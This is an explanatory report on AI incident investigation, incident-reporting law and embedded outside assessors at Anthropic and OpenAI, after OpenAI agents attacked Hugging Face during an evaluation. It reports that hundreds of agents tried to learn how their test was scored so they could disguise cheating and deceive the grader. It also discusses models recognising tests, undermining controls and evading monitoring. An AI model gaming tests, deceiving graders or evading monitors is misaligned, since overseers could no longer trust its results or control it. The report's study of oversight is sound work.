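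Even that proposal relied on companies to cooperate. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, want Congress to create an agency modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes in the United States. The NTSB can issue subpoenas, speak to employees and hire outside experts, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records for it.

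| | Wijk and colleagues | An AI agency with similar powers |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a case | Needed OpenAI's invitation | Could act without one |
| Dates and questions | OpenAI set the dates and had to agree to the questions | Would set its own, within the limits of the incident |
| Records | Could ask for more | Could demand them, and the company would have to preserve them |
| Staff | Spoke at length with nine researchers | Could also compel managers to testify |
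| Main model | Could not run it | Could demand to examine it |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Would decide for itself, with legal protection for some secrets |
| Preventing a repeat | Could not assess OpenAI's plans | Could assess them and recommend changes |

The power to compel testimony would probably have made the biggest difference. The transcripts are good evidence of what the agents did, but investigators would need internal messages and interviews with managers to find out who at OpenAI knew about the warning signs and what they did about them. In the Robodebt case, the Ombudsman relied heavily on what officials chose to hand over, and the full story came out only when a royal commission could demand evidence.

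The NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations, so with an agency like it, someone else would still have to order repairs. The agency would also need staff who understand these systems, and Arnold and Llerena expect it to work with groups such as METR. To protect developers, they would let it open a case only when clearly defined triggers are met and would keep other agencies from running duplicate investigations.

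Prosecutors already have some powers to demand evidence, but they look for breaches of the law, whereas an accident investigator would look mainly for causes. In August a group of State attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI that it might have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection law. California's attorney general has opened an investigation. In a letter posted by the Office of Representative Casar, members of Congress asked for the logs and public hearings, but Mission Local reported that such requests had achieved little.

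### What voluntary access achieved

The investigators respond to their critics that OpenAI brought them in early and gave them more access when they asked. It agreed to the investigation eight days after admitting responsibility, while its own inquiry was still under way, and the report came out four weeks later. Without the two extra visits, they would have had fewer than a quarter of the transcripts. They praise OpenAI's staff for answering questions at a very busy time.

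They also found things that OpenAI might have preferred to keep quiet. About 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could disguise their cheating. The agents could already produce the answers, although early accounts had described the attack as an attempt to steal them.

This is a good argument for letting outsiders in quickly, but it doesn't count against giving an agency legal powers as well. A company could still invite METR in the first week, and the agency could investigate the remaining questions. If companies had to cooperate, investigators would also have less reason to soften a report for fear of losing access.

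A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that without the companies' own disclosures, no independent institution would have discovered or confirmed such incidents, or required the companies to report them. In this case, Hugging Face had already detected the attack and made it public, but OpenAI revealed whose agents were responsible. A less capable victim might not have noticed the attack.

### Why California's law did not require a report

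California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, according to the text at Counsel Stack. Legislators called timely reporting of these incidents "essential" in the law's findings (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

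The law defines a *critical safety incident* as one of four things. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists the first three, and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, quote the last:

- "unauthorized access to, modifications of, or exfiltration of" a model's weights, if this leads to death or bodily injury
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
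- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", if this happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The agents injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so the first three categories don't apply.

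The fourth is less clear. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI ran. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because the test was meant to measure hacking, not to bring out deception. They thought the hardest condition to meet was an increased risk of catastrophe, and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws probably did not apply either.

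At a hearing on August 10, more than two weeks before the full reports came out, an official from California's emergency office said the incident "did not meet the threshold". The investigators then found that agents had tried to deceive the scoring system, which makes the first condition easier to meet. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about the possibility of losing control of AI systems, which is at least some evidence of increased risk. Whether the incident met the threshold therefore looks less clear now than it did at the hearing.

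The definition also has a practical flaw. To decide whether an incident is reportable, someone must already know whether the model was deceptive and what its behaviour implies about future risks. Arnold and Llerena point out that incident reports are supposed to provide this information.

Even if the reporting duty had applied, it would have added little. Counting from July 20, OpenAI would have had until August 4 to report, two weeks after its public announcement. The law requires little more than a date and a short summary, and the public could not have obtained the report through a records request, because California's *SB 53* exempts such reports from the state's public records law. The duty would matter more for a company that wanted to say nothing. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether such a company is complying, and the chair of the Assembly committee that held the hearing said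 it was unclear whether any company was.

### Changes proposed since July

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits of leading developers' safety practices, which SB 53 does not require.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but on August 21 it asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential data. That description fits what happened to Hugging Face, whose chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure on August 3, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

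In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), an executive at another AI company said the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he accepted that the safeguards might still be necessary. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the state's legislative session. In late November, Goyal and colleagues still described SB 53's reporting duty as narrow.

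Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report unexpected events, advanced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and failures of safety or security, even when nobody is harmed. An agency could update the list and investigate further. Developers could send a brief notice first and the details after dealing with the emergency. They might look less hard for problems they would have to report, so Arnold and Llerena would also set minimum standards for their risk assessments.

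Several proposals have also reached Congress:

- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) adds that it would require incident reports and the preservation of forensic records.
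- The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Warner, aims to improve the tracking of AI security and safety incidents.
- OpenAI asked in September for compulsory national rules that would include incident reporting and independent assessment, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reports.
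- A bill from members of both parties would create a cyber and AI review board, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*.

The Kill Switch Act's duty to preserve records resembles the rule that aircraft operators must preserve wreckage. The review board comes closest to the agency that Arnold and Llerena want, but it would need the power to demand documents and testimony to answer the questions left open at OpenAI.

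## Outside assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI after it happened. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to let outsiders work inside the company and check its safety work while models are still in development. The companies call these outsiders embedded assessors or evaluators. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place in large banks.

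Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised such access in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on September 12. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses too much. A model can do serious damage inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

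Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wanted to become an embedded evaluator itself when it published this argument. But the Hugging Face attack supports the argument, because nearly all the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released.

### Two sets of terms

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a six-person team from METR, the nonprofit that had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, was getting "employee-like access". According to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*), the team's access to internal tools is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants METR to see the evidence and tell the public what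 it concludes. SecureBio and Accenture also work as evaluators for Anthropic, but with less access and narrower rights to publish.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Each has its own subject:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
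- METR will look for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended, in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning to date. (This is training in which a model learns from rewards.) OpenAI also plans to have METR test its monitoring.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research group, will assess how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, which is earning a high score without doing the task properly.
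- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training.

The table compares the main terms. They differ among OpenAI's four assessors, so some entries apply to only one of them.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk assessments of Anthropic's models and practices | A separate, agreed subject for each assessor |
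| People and time | Six staff | Apollo has six staff for four months, and Transluce has six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, data and documents. Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides |
| Payment | None for METR's September evaluation of a new model | None for Transluce, though OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors write their own reports, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
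| Redaction | Anthropic can remove some information, and METR can say whether it mattered | OpenAI can ask for non-public information to come out, and Transluce and Apollo can say how this affected their conclusions |
| After a bad finding | METR can publish it, and Anthropic decides what to do | Transluce's full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

OpenAI's terms are much tighter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will not have access comparable to an employee's. They will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish any results about internal-only models, so the public report will leave out the kind of model that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI also has to approve each member of Transluce's team. In return, Transluce may publish a list of what it asked for and what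 OpenAI refused, and it can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives or to the board's committee.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The article also reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

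Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, for example, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI for a statement. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited the findings. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it may discourage employees from reporting problems, because they would know the company might soon hear about it.

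Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary invitation to them. He thinks the terms plausibly satisfy the White House Accord but fall short of Altman's pledge. He also describes Goodfire's role as much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. That would make Goodfire's work a second-party audit at most.

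### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, argues that as of July 2026 there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment. The argument rests on eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to be good at doing harm unnoticed.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about should cause little harm.
3. The models are very unlikely to have severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects everything they do.
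4. Severe, undiscovered misalignment that appears only in some situations should cause little harm.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment, or from misalignment that appears only in some situations.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from undiscovered misalignment that affects everything a model does.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which a catastrophe could happen.
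8. There is little risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned.

A catastrophe would require a model that can cause one, is disposed to do so, and gets past the safeguards. The first claim is about ability, the next three are mostly about disposition, and the fifth and sixth are about safeguards.

Anthropic's argument for the third claim depends on combining four uncertain kinds of evidence: its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training methods, an analysis of how it trained these particular models, and direct tests of their behaviour. It says that two of these make hidden misalignment "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely", but that together they make it "very unlikely".

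That is reasonable if the four kinds of evidence would fail for different reasons. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each had an independent 30 percent chance of missing a misaligned model. The chance of all four missing it would be 0.3⁴, or 0.8 percent. But a model that recognises tests could pass the current ones, and earlier models with the same ability could have made Anthropic's past experience look better than it was. In the worst case, the same weakness would make all four fail together, and the chance would stay at 30 percent. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

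METR's review came out on October 20. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that they started before the embedded arrangement and did not have the access it provided. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether the evidence in it supported the conclusion, but not whether Anthropic had collected and described that evidence correctly.

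Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would have revealed a higher risk.

This makes their agreement much less reassuring than it first appears. If limited ability keeps people safe, the conclusion may no longer be true for a more capable model. METR had already published an evaluation of a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.1, seven weeks before the review.

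The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since details of how monitoring fails could help someone evade it. But a reader of the public report would have thought too highly of the safeguards, and could not have known this without METR.

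The terms of the review were poor because they allowed Anthropic to redact any part of it or stop its publication. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers say they made only minor changes after its comments and did not alter any conclusions.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May 2026, when it reviewed an earlier report, from February, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how people used the models. METR criticised the sample size and the wording of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have rejected it based on the report alone. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report, so criticism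 can have some effect even when the critic cannot demand a correction.

### More access, and more redaction

On November 5, METR published two documents based on much deeper access. For the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic provided the private version of its August report and a lot of other non-public data. METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic writes these thresholds itself and updated this one in the August report.

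The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether they mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

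Anthropic had removed nothing from the October review, for which METR had only a report to read. It makes sense that deeper access leads to more redaction, since an outsider who sees more confidential material has more to leave out. METR had also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain which was right. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on evidence that experts could interpret differently.

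An earlier exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, caused less trouble. It covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. The subject probably makes a difference, because competitors would gain more from learning a company's research methods than from learning about most of its safety problems.

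### Four levels of assurance

People often use the word "audit" loosely. A 2026 scoping review of audits of integrated AI systems found that many had no independent auditor or no fixed standard to audit against. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter definition for the leading developers, in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. Staff of three outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, contributed to the paper, so assessors helped define what their own work should involve.

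The paper's main tool is a scale of four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit. The paper describes the cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can use | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Query access to several versions of a model, some documents, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
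| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, incident records, interviews across several departments | Hidden training runs and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything inside the models, safety-related internal messages, authority to examine any decision | Sophisticated deception that also corrupts the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
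| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several independently chosen teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The auditor takes less on trust at each higher level. An AAL-1 auditor mostly accepts what the company says, and might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered directly, and might repeat a sample of the company's tests and confirm that the company followed its own rules for a release. An AAL-3 auditor watches major decisions as they happen. An AAL-4 auditor assumes that a well-funded company is actively trying to cheat, and borrows methods from arms control treaty verification.

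Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for those with the most advanced models. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible in the first half of 2026. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment.

METR's September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 is close to AAL-1. METR (2026) worked mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days to test the model. METR did not test anything for the October review.

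METR's new position at Anthropic could support an audit at AAL-2. AAL-3 would require METR to have the authority to examine whatever it chose, not just permission to use most of the company's tools. At OpenAI, Apollo's four months are long enough for AAL-2, and Transluce will see safety documents and training transcripts of the kind an AAL-2 audit uses. But AAL-2 also includes interviews across the company, so it is a serious gap if only two of the four assessors can speak to employees. The lack of Slack access matters less by this standard, because the paper calls for continuous access to internal messages only at AAL-3.

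Brundage and colleagues also warn against *abstraction errors*, in which an auditor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. They want auditors to consider the company as a whole, including its computers and its management. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run. Finding no misaligned behaviour there would be little evidence about OpenAI's other runs or about who at the company responds to a warning. OpenAI's four subjects mostly concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so even together they leave out a lot, such as protection against theft of the models.

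The paper also proposes standards for the reports:

- Each report should state its scope, its assurance level, its conclusions and reasoning, and its recommendations.
- The company may correct factual errors but may not unduly influence the conclusions.
- The public may get a redacted version, while the board, the executives and in some cases regulators get the full one.
- A report should state the assumptions it depends on, and it should lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds.

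Transluce meets several of these conditions. It will describe its working conditions using a published standard, AEF-1, and give the board's committee an unredacted copy. METR clearly states what access it had and what effect the redactions had. The rule about lapsing would have been useful for the October review, because METR's agreement depended on the model's limited abilities. Under that rule, the favourable conclusion would have stopped applying once there was a new, more capable model, until someone repeated the work.

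### Is METR independent enough?

Brundage and colleagues set stricter independence rules for higher assurance levels. At AAL-1, auditors disclose conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, they also publish the terms of their engagement, earn money from a range of sources, and observe a waiting period when moving between auditing and industry. At AAL-3, the audited company may not pay them, and an oversight body can see the full report and inspect the audit itself.

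Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its September evaluation, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI. Both are more financially independent than the audit firms that online platforms hire under the Digital Services Act.

Money is only part of the problem. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written a month before the arrangement began, Gyges (2026) answers no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. An accountant would also be hard to dismiss, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff for the job.

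The comparison with bank examiners is weakest on independence and authority. A regulator appoints a bank's examiners and can act on their findings, and the bank cannot dismiss them. Anthropic, however, can end METR's access, and METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and its colleague from Redwood Research admitted that hoping for future invitations had affected some of their drafting.

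Still, METR's published work does not read like that of a captured auditor. Within three weeks in autumn 2026, it called one part of Anthropic's risk report far from adequate and suggested that the company might have crossed its own warning threshold. It also found that the public report made the monitoring look too good, which an assessor with no ties to the industry and no access could not have done. However, readers cannot tell from the published criticism what METR decided to leave out, and all of these documents accept Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low.

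Apollo Research is in a similar position. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the pilot builds on joint work with OpenAI, including tests of training methods meant to prevent scheming. Apollo will now examine whether OpenAI's training encourages models to undermine the controls on them. Apollo's experience should help it find problems, but it may be slow to doubt methods it has already tested.

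The best assessor would have both deep access and independence, which are compatible when a company opens its records to an outsider whom someone else has chosen and paid. If the company redacts the evidence, readers can't check the reasoning and must rely on the assessor's reputation, so independence matters most when the assessor has the deepest access. Someone other than the company could also check the redactions. For example, an oversight body could read the full report and confirm that the public summary is fair. Brundage and colleagues want such a body to set standards, with government approval, and to be able to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

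Assessors also need skill, in addition to independence and access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Most people who understand these models well enough to assess them have worked at the companies or know people there. A strict ban on social ties could exclude many of the best candidates, at least until more people learn to do the work elsewhere.

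### What the law requires

Neither California nor New York makes these companies accept outside assessors. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also say how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none would only have to say so. New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law and also relies on disclosure.

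The EU goes somewhat further. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including with simulated attacks, but lets developers do this themselves. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models, unless a model is as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. Signing the code is the simplest way to show compliance with the Act. The European Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model without the company's invitation, and could act on their findings.

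The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that provides for licensed verification organisations, would make part of METR's arrangement with Anthropic a legal duty for very large developers. Assessors would then have less reason to fear losing access after a critical report, but a developer that could choose among several licensed organisations might still look for a lenient one.

Anthropic drafted its own federal bill, which leaked in October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Anthropic's bill would have overridden so much state law that he was not sure it was better than passing nothing.
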